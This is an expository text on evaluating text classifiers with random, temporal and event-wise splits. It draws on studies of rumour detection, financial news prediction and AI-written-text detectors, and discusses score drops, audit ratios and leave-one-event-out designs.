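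Even a well-matched control cannot separate drift from repetition. The control classifier trains on texts from the same weeks as the test texts, so it benefits from current vocabulary, near-duplicates, and posts about the same events. In the crisis study by Pramanick and colleagues, some control tweets may be retweets of test tweets. To isolate drift, a researcher would also have to remove the copies and ensure that no event appears in both the control set and the test set.

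### What stays on both sides of the cut

An event can continue past the cutoff date, as the flood in the invented dataset did. The crisis study is an extreme case because it splits the tweets about each disaster by date. Its Hurricane Sandy data covers only 17 days, so a classifier trained on the first half has already learned from many tweets about the same storm it is tested on. The result measures how well a classifier works on later tweets about the same disaster, but not how well it would work on the next disaster.

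Some stories also come back without any new event. The Weibo collection contains two nearly identical warnings about a woman who supposedly died after drinking from a dirty can. The story isn't tied to a date or place, so it could circulate in any year. Mu and colleagues found that such long-standing rumours make up less than 5% of their data, but the share would probably be higher in a collection of health myths.

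The same authors also appear on both sides of a split by date. In *How to evaluate sentiment classifiers for Twitter time-ordered data?*, Mozetič, Torgo and colleagues (2018) name influential users, communities and individual habits as sources of dependence that such a split doesn't remove. The video diaries of Ganesan and colleagues showed that a model can do well on later days largely by recognising people. That might not matter to a comment moderator, who will see the regular commenters again, but a researcher who wants to know how the classifier handles new authors has to split by author as well.

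### The cost of withholding recent data

Some researchers may object that a temporal split puts the classifier at a disadvantage by keeping the newest labelled texts out of training. These texts are the most useful for predicting what comes next, and anyone who puts a classifier to use would train it on all the texts available.

Mozetič and colleagues divided about 1.5 million tweets in 13 languages into 138 overlapping datasets. For each dataset, they trained a sentiment classifier on a stretch of tweets and tested it on up to 10,000 of the tweets that came next. They scored the classifier with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement with the human labels and 0 for chance-level agreement. They then checked how well six methods could predict that score from the training tweets alone.

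| Method applied to the first stretch | Median error |
|---|---|
| Random cross-validation | +0.046 |
| Blocked cross-validation | +0.009 to +0.013 |
| Testing on later tweets | −0.020 to −0.031 |

Blocked cross-validation holds out each tenth of the stretch in turn as one continuous block and trains on the tweets before and after it. Testing on later tweets did underestimate performance, probably in part because each trial trained on only a portion of the stretch, while the classifier being assessed trained on all of it. But random cross-validation overestimated performance by a larger margin. Mozetič and colleagues found no significant difference between the best blocked method and the best method that tests on later tweets, and they advise against random cross-validation for data of this kind.

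The main reply to the objection is that the same limit applies in real use, where nobody has labels for tomorrow's posts. Withholding the test period from training is therefore correct, and after the test the researcher can retrain on all the data before putting the classifier to use. The objection is stronger against the usual development set, which uses the newest texts before the cut, because those texts would be available for training in real use.

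Cai and Ye (2025), in *Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift*, compared ways of choosing a development set from tabular data, for tasks such as predicting delivery times. They always tested on later records and changed only how they divided the earlier records into training and development sets. Choosing the development set at random, instead of taking the latest of those earlier records, improved performance by an average of 2.17% across eleven methods.

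They then used three of the methods to separate two causes. The first was the time gap between the training data and the test period. Moving the training data closer to the test period, with the same development set, improved results by 1.62%. The second was that the development records followed the training records too closely to show how the model would do further ahead in time. Using a development set further from the training data improved results by 0.59%.

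They propose training on the newest records and using older ones for development, with a gap between the two similar to that between training and test. This gained 2.18%, about the same as the random choice, and was much more stable. The standard deviation of the scores rose by 17% relative to the usual temporal split, compared with 154% for the random choice. These results do not support choosing the test set at random.

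It is unclear how far this applies to posts about news events. A random development set would share events and near-duplicates with the training set, so it would tend to favour settings that help the classifier memorise names. A development set made of the latest posts may come from an unusual week. In Mu and colleagues' split of PHEME, the development set is 12% rumours, while the training set is 35% and the test set 41%. Holzinger and Colletti avoid choosing between the two kinds of development set by training for a fixed number of rounds and keeping the final model. Another option is to choose the settings on the latest pre-test posts, then retrain with those settings on the training and development posts together.

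## How far scores fall on later data, and why the fall varies

Text classifiers have scored anywhere from zero to more than 40 points lower on temporal splits than on random ones. The drop varies widely even within a single dataset, when only the classifier or its features change.

### Sixteen classifiers on the same financial news

In *Temporal Leakage in Financial News NLP*, Xue and colleagues used 49,799 news articles to predict whether a company's share price would rise or fall over the next trading day. The articles date from 2020 to 2025, and about four-fifths are from 2025. For the temporal split, they trained on the 21,654 articles published before April 2025, used those from April and May for development, and tested on the 17,279 published from June onwards. For comparison, they averaged the scores from ten random splits of the same sizes.

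They tried 16 combinations of features and model. Thirteen of these feed some numerical description of the text to a standard classifier. The other three are pretrained language models that they fine-tuned, which means continuing the model's training on the labelled articles. They summarise each comparison with an audit ratio:

audit ratio = average MCC under the random splits / MCC under the temporal split.

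A ratio of 1 means the random split did not inflate the score. The table below covers ten of the combinations and also shows the drop. Gradient boosting is a classifier that adds small decision trees one at a time, each correcting the errors of those before it. MiniLM is a small general-purpose language model, and FinBERT is a version of BERT adapted to financial text. "Frozen" means the classifier uses the language model's output but leaves the model unchanged.

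| Features | Classifier | Random MCC | Temporal MCC | Audit ratio | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Title words | logistic regression | 0.022 | 0.013 | 1.6 | 0.009 |
| Title words | gradient boosting | 0.026 | 0.029 | 0.9 | −0.003 |
| Title words | random forest | 0.045 | 0.024 | 1.9 | 0.021 |
| Title and body words | random forest | 0.106 | 0.032 | 3.3 | 0.074 |
| Words and metadata | random forest | 0.157 | 0.032 | 4.9 | 0.125 |
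| Words and metadata | gradient boosting | 0.076 | 0.012 | 6.5 | 0.064 |
| MiniLM, frozen | random forest | 0.178 | 0.033 | 5.4 | 0.145 |
| FinBERT, frozen | logistic regression | 0.068 | 0.060 | 1.1 | 0.008 |
| FinBERT, frozen | random forest | 0.154 | 0.051 | 3.0 | 0.103 |
| FinBERT, fine-tuned | (none) | 0.174 | 0.064 | 2.7 | 0.110 |

Xue and colleagues report in their abstract that the ratio ranges from 1.1 to 6.5, but it is 0.9 for gradient boosting on title words, which did slightly better on later articles. Gradient boosting on words and metadata has the highest ratio, 6.5, and a drop of 0.064, but the random forest on MiniLM has more than twice that drop with a lower ratio.

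The ratio is unreliable because it divides by a number close to zero. For a classifier with no skill, the standard error of the MCC is about 1/√n, which is 0.0076 for 17,279 test articles. The temporal score of 0.012 is therefore compatible with a true value from about −0.003 to 0.027. If the true value were 0.027, the ratio would be 2.8. The ratio of 28.9 mentioned earlier came from a random forest on a second collection of financial news, where the drop was only 0.028.

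In absolute terms, the random forest's score falls more than logistic regression's on every set of features. Adding the body text and metadata to the title raised the forest's score from 0.045 to 0.157 under the random split, but only from 0.024 to 0.032 under the temporal one. This is probably because share prices tend to move together, so articles from the same day share a label more often than by chance. A flexible classifier with many features can learn to recognise particular days, companies and deals, which helps when the test articles come from the same days but not when they come from the following summer.

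Fine-tuning FinBERT had a similar effect. It raised the MCC from 0.068 to 0.174 under the random split, but only from 0.060 to 0.064 under the temporal split. With equal numbers of rises and falls, an MCC of 0.174 corresponds to an accuracy of about 59%, and 0.064 to about 53%. Published work on this task typically reports accuracies from the high 50s to the mid-60s, so the inflated score would not have looked unusual.

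Part of the fine-tuned model's drop comes from the mismatch in sizes mentioned earlier. Its random split had about 34,900 training articles (70% of the total), while the temporal split had 21,654. When Xue and colleagues matched the sizes, the random-split score fell to 0.112 and the drop shrank to 0.048. The extra training articles are a more likely cause of the higher first score than the smaller test set, which Xue and colleagues blame, because a small test set makes a score noisier but not higher on average.

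### The signal that survived in merger news

None of the classifiers in the table did much better than chance on later articles. Xue and colleagues then looked at types of news separately, such as lawsuits, earnings reports and clinical studies. In a pilot with twelve types, only mergers and acquisitions had a consistently positive score, in seven of eight months. The researchers trained a logistic regression on the words of 731 merger articles, chose its settings on the next 369, and tested it once on 786 articles from June to August 2025.

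The MCC was 0.138. To check whether this could be luck, they shuffled the test labels 10,000 times, which gave scores centred on zero with a standard deviation of 0.036. Fewer than one shuffle in a thousand gave a score as far from zero as 0.138, and the result remains significant after correcting for having started with twelve types. The score was positive in all three months. A random split gave no advantage (the audit ratio was 0.76), which suggests that the classifier was not relying on patterns peculiar to its training months. The classifier also beat the fine-tuned language models, which scored between 0.034 and 0.067 on the same articles.

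There are good reasons not to trade on this. When Xue and colleagues retrained the classifier with the same settings but included the April and May articles, the score halved to 0.068 and turned negative in one of the three months. Anyone using the classifier in June would have included those articles, so 0.068 is arguably the more realistic estimate. The classifier also failed on American merger news from 2009 to 2020, scoring −0.016. Part of the signal seems to come from company names, since replacing them with a placeholder lowered the merger score by 0.045. The same change raised the scores for lawsuits, earnings and clinical studies, where the names had apparently been making predictions worse.

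### Detectors of AI-written text

The financial classifiers were tested on articles published a few months after their training data. For a detector of AI-written text, the number of months matters less than which AI models have come out in the meantime, because the AI-written class changes whenever a company releases a new model.

In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, Nakajima and Mizuno (2026) took 4,000 scientific abstracts published between 2009 and 2018 and had 23 versions of language models rewrite each one. The versions came from OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba and dated from June 2023 to August 2026. The researchers trained detectors to tell the rewrites from the originals, keeping each abstract and its rewrites on the same side of the split. They set each detector's threshold so that it would wrongly flag 1% of human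 abstracts.

A detector trained on the version it was looking for caught 99.9% of the rewrites in the median case. In the more realistic test, where the detector was trained only on the same company's earlier versions, it still caught more than 85% in 18 of 20 cases. The two exceptions were GPT-5, the first version of a new generation, at 26.6%, and Meta's Muse-Glimmer, the first open-weight model of a new family, at 3.8%. Training on every company's earlier versions did not help with GPT-5, where the rate was 26.7%. Nakajima and Mizuno found that these two versions also differed most from their predecessors in choice of words.

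Plotted against time, the detection rate would therefore stay roughly level except for two sharp drops. Without any updates, a detector trained on GPT-4 caught at most 0.6% of the rewrites by any OpenAI version from GPT-5 onwards, while one trained on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 still caught 86% of those by Qwen3.8. Pangram, a commercial detector, missed 6.5% of the GPT-5 rewrites and 79.8% of the Muse-Glimmer ones, and across all 23 versions its miss rate was not significantly related to release date.

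Human writing changes too, but more smoothly. In *Hitting a Moving Target*, Ren, Raghavan and Garg (2026) tested how a detector trained on old human text would treat newer human text. Nobody can be sure that a recent abstract is free of AI, so they used older ones. They trained the detector on sentences from 2010 abstracts and AI rewrites of them, then tested it on abstracts up to 2020. It recognised 85.9% of the human sentences from 2010 but only 73.4% of those from 2020. A widely used method that estimates the AI-written share of a collection from word frequencies gave 15.1% for 2020, when the true share must have been close to zero.

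Ren and colleagues also adapted a detector to each year using unlabelled texts from that year. Its accuracy on human sentences barely changed, from 90.2% to 89.8%, although this version was worse at catching AI text. This suggests that the sentences from 2020 were no harder to classify, and that the loss occurred because what the detector had learned about human writing was out of date.

Some evaluations of detectors found no decay. *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment* (2026) reports that detectors trained on essays from one GPT-family model transferred well to essays from others. In *LLMTrace* (2025), a bilingual collection of AI-written text, one detector did better on newer models, with F1 rising by about 11 points per year of release date. The paper's explanation is that the oldest models in the test set were small open ones that were rare in the training data. The newer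 models were therefore also more familiar to the detector, and that familiarity probably caused the rise.

### The earlier record

Two studies from 2021 appear to disagree about how far scores fall on later data. In *Time Waits for No One! Analysis and Challenges of Temporal Misalignment*, Luu, Khashabi and colleagues fine-tuned the language model GPT-2 on eight tasks and found that scores fell by up to 40 points over five years. Agarwal and Nenkova found that performance on some tasks did not deteriorate.

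Luu and colleagues hold the test period fixed and vary the training period, using the same amount of data each time. If S(a, b) is the score of a model trained on period a and tested on period b, they compute

D(a, b) = [S(b, b) − S(a, b)] × sign(a − b)

for every training period and fit a straight line to the results. The sign makes losses from older training data negative and losses from newer data positive, so that one line can fit both sides. Its slope, averaged over the test periods, is the number of points lost per period of separation. For predicting a US politician's party from a tweet, the slope was 7.72 points per year, or about 39 over five years. For predicting the star rating of a Yelp review, it was 0.26, or about one point over five years.

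Agarwal and Nenkova instead tested the same model on successively later periods. RoBERTa, trained on product reviews from 2001–2003 to detect negative ones, scored 69.9 on reviews from 2004–2006 and 73.9 on those from 2016–2018. A model trained on reviews from 2013–2015 scored 78.9 on the 2016–2018 reviews, so the older training data still lowered the score by 5 points. The later reviews were probably easier to classify, which hid this loss. In a test of assigning *New York Times* articles to sections, the score of a model trained on articles from 1987–1989 fell from 84.2 to 78.2, and newer training data would have raised it to 86.6.

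The two studies are therefore compatible. Classifiers usually score somewhat lower with old training data than they would with newer data, but whether scores fall on later texts depends on whether those texts are easier or harder to classify. In the control designs described earlier, Ushio and Camacho-Collados found little or no loss for topics and sentiment, while Justen and colleagues found a loss of about 6 points for comment moderation.

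For the 2022 Wild-Time benchmark, Yao and colleagues compared accuracy on held-out texts from the training years with accuracy on later texts. Accuracy fell from 79.4% to 70.4% for sorting news headlines into categories and from 53.8% to 45.9% for sorting scientific papers by their titles, relative drops of 11% and 15%. The 20% average drop they report for the whole benchmark also covers images and hospital records. They only included datasets that showed a substantial drop, so the benchmark cannot be used to estimate how common such drops are.

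The table gives macro-F1 scores from Mu and colleagues' 2023 comparison of random and temporal splits for rumour classification. For Twitter16 and Weibo, the temporal split is stratified by class.

| | Training posts | Logistic regression | Drop | BERT | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter15 | 519 | 85.0 → 56.4 | 28.6 | 87.9 → 52.9 | 35.0 |
| Twitter16 | 288 | 89.3 → 48.7 | 40.6 | 91.5 → 47.2 | 44.3 |
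| PHEME | 4,061 | 80.9 → 63.9 | 17.0 | 84.8 → 73.7 | 11.1 |
| Weibo | 3,264 | 90.1 → 77.9 | 12.2 | 91.2 → 87.5 | 3.7 |

On Twitter16, a BERT classifier appeared to be more than 90% accurate, but it did no better than a coin flip on later posts.

### Gap and task

A longer gap between training and test data usually means a larger loss, but how regularly the loss grows depends on how steadily the data changes. In the party task, the correlation between time and loss was 0.98. Politicians' topics and alliances shift every year, so each extra year adds to the loss. In the Yelp task, the correlation was 0.30 and not significant, because scores hardly fell. For the AI detectors, a gap of a few months could be harmless or cause a severe loss, depending on whether a new generation of models was released during it. Reporting the length of the gap is useful, but the length alone is not enough to predict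 the drop on a new task.

The task matters more than the platform the texts come from. Luu and colleagues also trained GPT-2 to classify names in tweets as people, places or organisations. Scores on that task fell by 0.96 points per period, an eighth of the fall on the party task, which also uses tweets. The words around a person's name change slowly, while the words that distinguish a Democrat from a Republican depend on who is in office and what the parties are fighting about. For example, a complaint about the president was likely to come from a Republican in 2015 and from a Democrat in 2020.

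Scientific papers are somewhere in between. Yao and colleagues give the example of attacks on neural networks, a topic that began in computer security and moved into machine learning. The correct category for a title on that topic would have changed over time, however good the classifier was.

### Repeated events and the size of the dataset

Mu and colleagues found that the drop was much larger for Twitter15 and Twitter16, which have hundreds of posts, than for the two collections with thousands, and suggested that smaller datasets lead to larger drops. This is plausible because a small training set covers fewer events and phrases. But four collections are too few to separate the effect of size from other differences between them. Twitter15 and Twitter16 are also the only two whose collectors searched for posts claim by claim, so a random split puts several posts about the same event on both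 sides. BERT's drop is three times as large on PHEME as on Weibo, even though PHEME has more training posts.

A large dataset does not by itself prevent scores from falling on later data. The party task has 120,000 tweets and loses the most of any task in its study, and the collection of paper titles in Wild-Time contains two million. To test the effect of size properly, a researcher could cut the Weibo training set to 519 posts and repeat both splits.

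The small drop on Weibo may come from how the collection was built. Its false rumours come from a fact-checking platform, but its non-rumours come from mainstream news sources. A classifier can therefore do well by recognising the style of a news account, which stays the same when the news changes. Mu, Song and colleagues' classifier that used only facts about the author scored 88.7% on this collection under a random split and 93.6% under a temporal one. A small drop can thus reflect a shortcut that still works on later data, rather than an ability to judge new rumours.

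### More capable models

In financial news, the more flexible classifiers had larger drops. The rumour results only partly fit this pattern. BERT, by far the larger model, lost more than logistic regression on Twitter15 and Twitter16 but much less on PHEME and Weibo.

A model that can fit fine detail will pick up more of what is peculiar to its training period, which seems to make its scores fall further on later data. Pretraining on a large body of text seems to reduce the fall, because it gives a model some knowledge of words that its labelled examples don't contain. Agarwal and Nenkova tested the effect of pretraining by training a neural network from scratch on the newspaper-section task. Its score fell from 59.7 to 48.0 over the years in which the pretrained RoBERTa's fell from 84.2 to 78.2. The score of a smaller, compressed version of RoBERTa fell from 83.2 to 75.6, slightly more than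 the larger model's.

Holzinger and Colletti compared many model designs on Amazon reviews, scientific abstracts and yearbook portraits. The models that were most accurate within their training period tended to degrade fastest, because they relied on specific features that changed the most. Frozen pretrained models started with lower accuracy and declined more gradually.

A model with a larger drop can still be the better choice. Fine-tuned FinBERT dropped much more than the frozen version with logistic regression, but it scored very slightly higher on later articles. Its drop was larger because fine-tuning had raised its score on the random split. The choice between the two should therefore rest on their temporal scores rather than their drops. Mu and colleagues also add a caveat about BERT's resilience on rumours. BERT was trained after all four collections were compiled, so its training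 data may have included text about some of the test events.

### Changed balance or changed content

A later period can bring a new mix of labels as well as new content, and researchers can estimate how much each contributes to the fall in scores. Mu and colleagues tested temporal splits of PHEME with and without holding the proportion of rumours constant. BERT scored 75.7 with the proportion held constant and 73.7 without, against 84.8 under the random split. Holding it constant therefore recovered only 2 of the 11 points, and on Twitter15 it recovered none. It also changes which posts are in the test set, so the estimate is rough, but most of the loss on these two collections seems to come from the content. In hate speech detection, where Ushio and Camacho-Collados evened out the mix of labels, the mix accounted for about two-fifths of the gap.

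In the party task, Republican tweets outnumbered Democratic ones by more than two to one in 2015, and by 2020 the proportions had reversed. A model trained on 2015 tweets scored 91.4 on other tweets from that year and 48.4 on tweets from 2020. The model may have leaned towards Republicans because they were more common in its training data, but for a classifier this accurate, the reversal should lower the score by only a few points. Tossing a coin on a two-to-one mix gives a macro-F1 of about 49, so by 2020 the model had lost essentially all its ability to tell the parties apart.

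Luu and colleagues also tested whether new vocabulary caused the fall. They trained GPT-2 on a large number of unlabelled tweets from 2020 before fine-tuning it on the labelled ones from 2015. This extra training raised its score on 2020 tweets from 48.4 to 50.8. Fine-tuning on labelled tweets from 2020 instead gave 78.0. Exposure to the language of 2020 therefore added about 2 points, while labels showing which party used that language added about 30. This pattern fits concept drift much better than a change of topic alone.

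### Forwards and backwards

Mu, Song and colleagues compared forward and backward splits on five collections of rumours to see whether the direction of the split matters as well as the distance in time. Their forward split is the usual temporal one, and their backward split trains on the newest 70% of posts and tests on the oldest 20%. Weibo16 is the Weibo collection in the earlier table, Weibo20 is a similar collection of rumours from 2016 to 2020, and Sun-MM consists of tweets with images. The table gives BERT's accuracy.

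| | Posts | Random | Forward | Backward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter15 | 1,490 | 61.5% | 36.6% | 36.7% |
| Twitter16 | 818 | 59.8% | 38.0% | 42.8% |
| Weibo16 | 4,664 | 91.8% | 88.9% | 80.9% |
| Weibo20 | 6,068 | 92.0% | 73.8% | 89.8% |
| Sun-MM | 2,374 | 83.9% | 70.8% | 80.7% |

On Weibo20, BERT loses 18 points on the forward split and only 2 on the backward split. Elapsed time alone cannot explain the difference, because the backward split is the forward split reversed in time. On Weibo16, which comes from the same platform, the loss is larger on the backward split, at 11 points compared with 3 on the forward split.

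Mu, Song and colleagues conclude that accuracy is higher under backward splits than forward ones on every collection except Weibo16. They tested three models on each collection, and their results clearly and consistently support this conclusion on only two of the other four, Weibo20 and Sun-MM, where the backward advantage is 8 to 16 points. On Twitter15, the linear classifier scores 41.3% forward and 35.3% backward, and BERT's two scores differ by a tenth of a point. On Twitter16, all three models do better backward, but by less than 5 points on a test set of about 164 posts, where the standard error of a single accuracy is nearly 4 points. They also write that models on Twitter16 do worse under random splits than under backward ones, but they measured the opposite, with BERT scoring 59.8% under random splits and 42.8% under backward ones.

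They explain the backward advantage by saying that rumours recur, so the later posts used for training include versions of the older ones used for testing. Justen and colleagues suggested something similar for news comments. Recurrence may well be part of the explanation, but another of the rumour paper's experiments suggests that it isn't the main part. On Weibo20, a classifier given only facts about each post's author scored 69.9% forward and 83.1% backward. That 13-point difference is about the same as the 12 points for the version that also used the posts, even though this classifier had no text in which to recognise an old rumour. On Weibo16, it scored 93.6% forward and 68.3% backward, so it reproduces the reversal there too.

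A more likely cause is that the oldest and newest posts in these collections differ in how easily their labels can be predicted from the accounts that posted them. The forward and backward splits differ in both their training sets and their test sets, and either difference could produce the asymmetry. Mu, Song and colleagues also found that the proportion of words shared between training and test posts in Weibo20 is almost the same in both directions, which makes wording a less likely explanation.

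Where researchers held the test texts fixed, the drops forward and backward in time look more alike. GPT-2 trained on political tweets from 2020 scored 45.8 on tweets from 2015, while a model trained on 2015 tweets scored 91.4 on them. For AI detectors, Nakajima and Mizuno compared 104 pairs of versions from the same company. The detector trained on the earlier version caught fewer than half of the later version's rewrites in 47 pairs, and the detector trained on the later version caught fewer than half of the earlier one's in 41. An equivalent test for rumours would train one classifier on the posts before a block from the middle of Weibo20 and another on an equal number of posts after it, then score both on that block.

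## Splitting by event, and what happens to scores on unseen events

A temporal split tests a classifier on a new event only if that event began after the cut. To make sure that every test event is new, a researcher has to split the collection by event. Wu and Hooi define such a split formally. Let eᵢ be the event that post i discusses, and let

E_train = {eᵢ : post i is in the training set} and E_test = {eᵢ : post i is in the test set}.

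The split is event-wise if E_train ∩ E_test = ∅, meaning that no event appears in both the training and test sets. Dates, words and authors can still overlap. The definition doesn't cover the development set, whose events should also differ from the test events. Otherwise, the researcher could choose settings that happen to suit the test events.

### What counts as one event

Some collections come with event labels. Every post in Twitter15 and Twitter16 has an event ID, and PHEME sorts its posts into nine events. If a collection has no labels but was gathered by keyword search, the search terms can be used as event labels. Otherwise the researcher has to cluster the posts, for example by grouping those that use similar words and appeared within a few days of each other.

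When clustering posts by event, it is safer to merge too much than too little. If one flood is divided into two clusters, posts about it can end up in both training and test, which the split is meant to prevent. Merging two different floods only gives the researcher less freedom in dividing the data. Similar wording is a weak guide to whether posts describe the same event. In the invented dataset, "Police confirm two dead in Oakley" shares more words with the post about the Velden train crash than with the one naming Dan Reyes as the Oakley gunman. Clustering should therefore give more weight to dates and place names than to stock phrases.

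Event labels also need checking, because an "event" can be a whole shooting or one rumour about it. The IDs in Twitter15 belong to fact-checked claims, so if Snopes had checked two claims about the crash of flight MH17, a split by ID could put one in the training set and the other in the test set.

Holding out one rumour tests something different from holding out the whole event. Suppose a researcher holds out only the rumour about Dan Reyes (posts 3 and 4 of the invented dataset) and trains on the other ten posts, two of which concern the same shooting. The crude classifier, which copies the label of the training post with the most words in common, now wrongly labels post 3 true, because its only match is the word "Oakley" and both remaining Oakley posts are true. When the researcher held out the whole shooting, the classifier found no matching words for this post. Knowing about an event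 can therefore help or mislead a classifier judging a new rumour. Holding out one rumour suits a newsroom that has been labelling claims about a siege all morning and wants help with the next claim, while holding out the event suits a newsroom preparing for the next siege.

Tondulkar, Srijith and colleagues (2020), in *Hawkes Process Classification through Discriminative Modeling of Text*, used PHEME to test classifiers on both new threads and new events. The classifiers labelled each post in a thread as supporting, denying, questioning or commenting on a rumour. For the first test, they took each of the four largest events separately, trained on all but one of its threads and tested on the remaining thread. For the second, they combined eight events (4,554 tweets) and held out one event at a time. A neural network that reads the thread in order had an average macro-F1 of 0.48 on new threads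 and 0.32 on new events. But two of the six classifiers did better on new events, and one of these scored 0.23, up from 0.17 on new threads.

The probable reason is the amount of training data. For those four events, the event test allowed three to five times as many training tweets as the thread test. Several PHEME threads also often discuss the same story, so holding out a thread may not hold out a rumour. A researcher would need a control design like the one for temporal splits to isolate the effect of the boundary.

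Official test sets can mix events seen in training with new ones. RumourEval, a competition dataset built partly from PHEME, has 28 test threads. Most come from events that also appear in training, and the rest concern two new rumours, about the YouTuber Marina Joyce and Hillary Clinton's health. Kochkina and colleagues ran the same classifiers on this split and on whole unseen events from PHEME. The best earlier system had a macro-F1 of 0.54 on the RumourEval split and 0.34 on the unseen events. The two tests use different posts, and 28 threads are very few, so the gap is only a rough estimate of how much scores fall on unseen events.

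### Leave-one-event-out, step by step

With few events, a single event-wise split depends heavily on which of them the researcher holds out. Leave-one-event-out avoids this by testing on each in turn:

1. Choose a development event and use it to select the classifier's settings.
2. Hold out one event as the test set, and train a new classifier on the others.
3. Label the posts about the held-out event.
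4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for every other event, then combine the results.

Kochkina and colleagues chose the attack on the magazine *Charlie Hebdo* as their development event because its labels were fairly balanced, and tried 30 combinations of settings on it. They then also tested on this event, so they had tuned the classifier on part of the test data. The benefit was probably small, since the classifier did worse on *Charlie Hebdo* than on three of the other four large events. In one set of experiments in *Estimating predictive uncertainty for rumour verification models*, Kochkina and Liakata (2020) avoided this overlap by keeping the development event out of both the training data and the final score.

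An even stricter method is to choose the settings separately for each test event, using only the remaining events. With nine events and 30 combinations of settings, holding out each remaining event in turn would take 9 × 8 × 30 = 2,160 training runs. For collections like Twitter15, which has 298 events, Mu and colleagues consider even the basic method impractical. The usual solution is to hold out groups of events. Five groups of about 60 would need only five classifiers, and no event would appear in both the training and test sets.

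### Uneven events and the two averages

PHEME's events differ greatly in size, from 14 threads for the rumour about Michael Essien and Ebola to 2,079 for *Charlie Hebdo*. An accuracy of 50% has a standard error of 13 percentage points on 14 threads and about 1 point on 2,079. The classifiers also differ, because the one tested on *Charlie Hebdo* is trained on almost a third less data than the one tested on the Ebola rumour.

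The labels are also uneven. Almost all the Ferguson rumours are unverified, compared with only 20% of those in the other eight events, so a classifier trained on those eight will tend to label few rumours unverified. In Kochkina and colleagues' five-event experiment, the best classifier had a macro-F1 of 0.19 on Ferguson and between 0.33 and 0.43 on the other four events. A classifier can even do worse than always giving the same label. In Kochkina and Liakata's stricter experiment, the classifier labelled 27.8% of the rumours correctly, while always answering "true" would have been right for about 45%.

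A researcher can combine results across events by scoring each event and averaging the scores, or by pooling all the labelled posts and computing one score. Suppose a classifier gets 72 of 90 posts right on one event and 3 of 10 on another. The average over events is (80% + 30%) / 2 = 55%, but the pooled accuracy is 75/100 = 75%.

The two methods can give different macro-F1 scores even when the events are the same size. In this example, the classifier gives every post about an event the same label.

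| | True posts | False posts | Classifier's answer | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event A | 9 | 1 | always "true" | 0.47 |
| Event B | 1 | 9 | always "false" | 0.47 |
| Pooled | 10 | 10 | | 0.90 |

Within each event, the classifier cannot distinguish true posts from false ones, and its average score is 0.47. The pooled score is 0.90 because the classifier can identify which event had more false posts.

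Pooling predictions across events can give a higher score than averaging the scores for each event. The best classifier of Kochkina and colleagues has a pooled macro-F1 of 0.396 on the five largest PHEME events, but its five separate scores average only 0.329. Labelling every true or false rumour in PHEME "true" gives a pooled accuracy of 63%, but an average of 48% over the nine events, because three of the small events contain no true rumours.

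Macro-F1 can also be misleading for events where some labels are missing. All 14 Ebola threads are false, so a classifier that labels every one correctly has an F1 of 0/0 for the other two labels. Software that counts 0/0 as zero will give this perfect classifier a macro-F1 of 0.33. Pooling the predictions from all events before computing macro-F1 avoids the problem.

The average over events is the better estimate of how a classifier will do on a newsroom's next event, because each event counts once. It should be reported with the individual scores. The five accuracies behind the result above range from 34% to 65% and average 47%. Treating the five events as a random sample gives a 95% margin of error of about ±17 points. Treating the 1,972 rumours as independent would give about ±2 points, which is far too narrow. Labelling more posts about the same five events would do little to narrow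 the 17-point margin.

### Testing only on later events

Leave-one-event-out ignores the order of events, as the event-wise split of the invented dataset did. The five largest events in PHEME are the Ferguson unrest (August 2014), the Ottawa shooting (October), the Sydney siege (December), *Charlie Hebdo* (January 2015) and the Germanwings crash (March). When Ferguson is the test event, all the training events come later, and posts about them may refer back to it. Germanwings is the only test event for which all the training events come earlier, as they would in real use.

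The remedy is to put the events in order of their first posts and always test on a later one:

| Training events | Development event | Test event | Test threads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ferguson | Ottawa | Sydney | 1,221 |
| Ferguson, Ottawa | Sydney | *Charlie Hebdo* | 2,079 |
| Ferguson, Ottawa, Sydney | *Charlie Hebdo* | Germanwings | 469 |

After choosing the settings, the researcher can add the development event to the training data. This design leaves three test events instead of five, and the first classifier has very little training data. As with any expanding window, later classifiers have more training data than earlier ones.

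Mu and colleagues also used leave-one-event-out splits on PHEME to test how well classifiers distinguish rumours from non-rumours. The table lists the macro-F1 scores from these splits alongside those from their random and temporal splits.

| | Random | Temporal | Leave-one-event-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 80.9 | 63.9 | 63.2 |
| BERT | 84.8 | 73.7 | 70.7 |
| BERTweet (BERT-style model trained on tweets) | 85.0 | 71.6 | 71.4 |

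The paper describes the data as covering nine events, but its 5,802 posts are exactly the total for the five largest. The order of those events implies that the temporal test contained all 469 Germanwings threads and roughly the last 692 about *Charlie Hebdo*. About 60% of the test threads therefore concerned an event that was also in the training set. BERT still scored only 3 points higher on this test than on entirely new events, and its leave-one-event-out score has a standard deviation of 4.9. For this task, having seen the first posts about an attack seems to help little with the later ones, although the comparison is loose because the two tests use different posts.

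### How far scores fall on unseen events

Wu and Hooi made the widest comparison, with eight existing models. Four are pretrained language models, including BERT, and four also use the replies and the way a post spread. They set aside 10% of each collection for development and split the rest three to one into training and test sets, once by post and once by event. They ran each model 20 times and averaged its accuracy. The table gives the range of these averages across the eight models.

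| | Events mixed | Events separated |
|---|---|---|
| Twitter15 | 74.0–89.2% | 30.5–42.8% |
| Twitter16 | 72.7–90.2% | 28.8–44.3% |
| PHEME sample | 58.3–69.2% | 37.3–43.4% |

On unseen events in Twitter16, the weakest model was less than 4 points above the 25% expected from guessing.

A much simpler classifier did better than all eight on the two Twitter collections. It counts the words in a post and its replies, averages the counts and feeds the averages to a small neural network. It scored 48.7% on Twitter15. Wu and Hooi suggest that performance drops more for models with many parameters when the event cues they learned in training disappear.

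They then added information about each author's other posts, and accuracy rose to about 62% on Twitter15 and 65% on Twitter16. Most authors in Twitter15 posted under only one label, so knowing the author makes the label much easier to predict. An event-wise split allows this because, like a temporal split, it can put the same author in both the training and test sets. The gain may also come partly from the source shortcut in Twitter15 and Twitter16. On PHEME, which has one source, the best result with author information was only 3 points above the best of the eight models.

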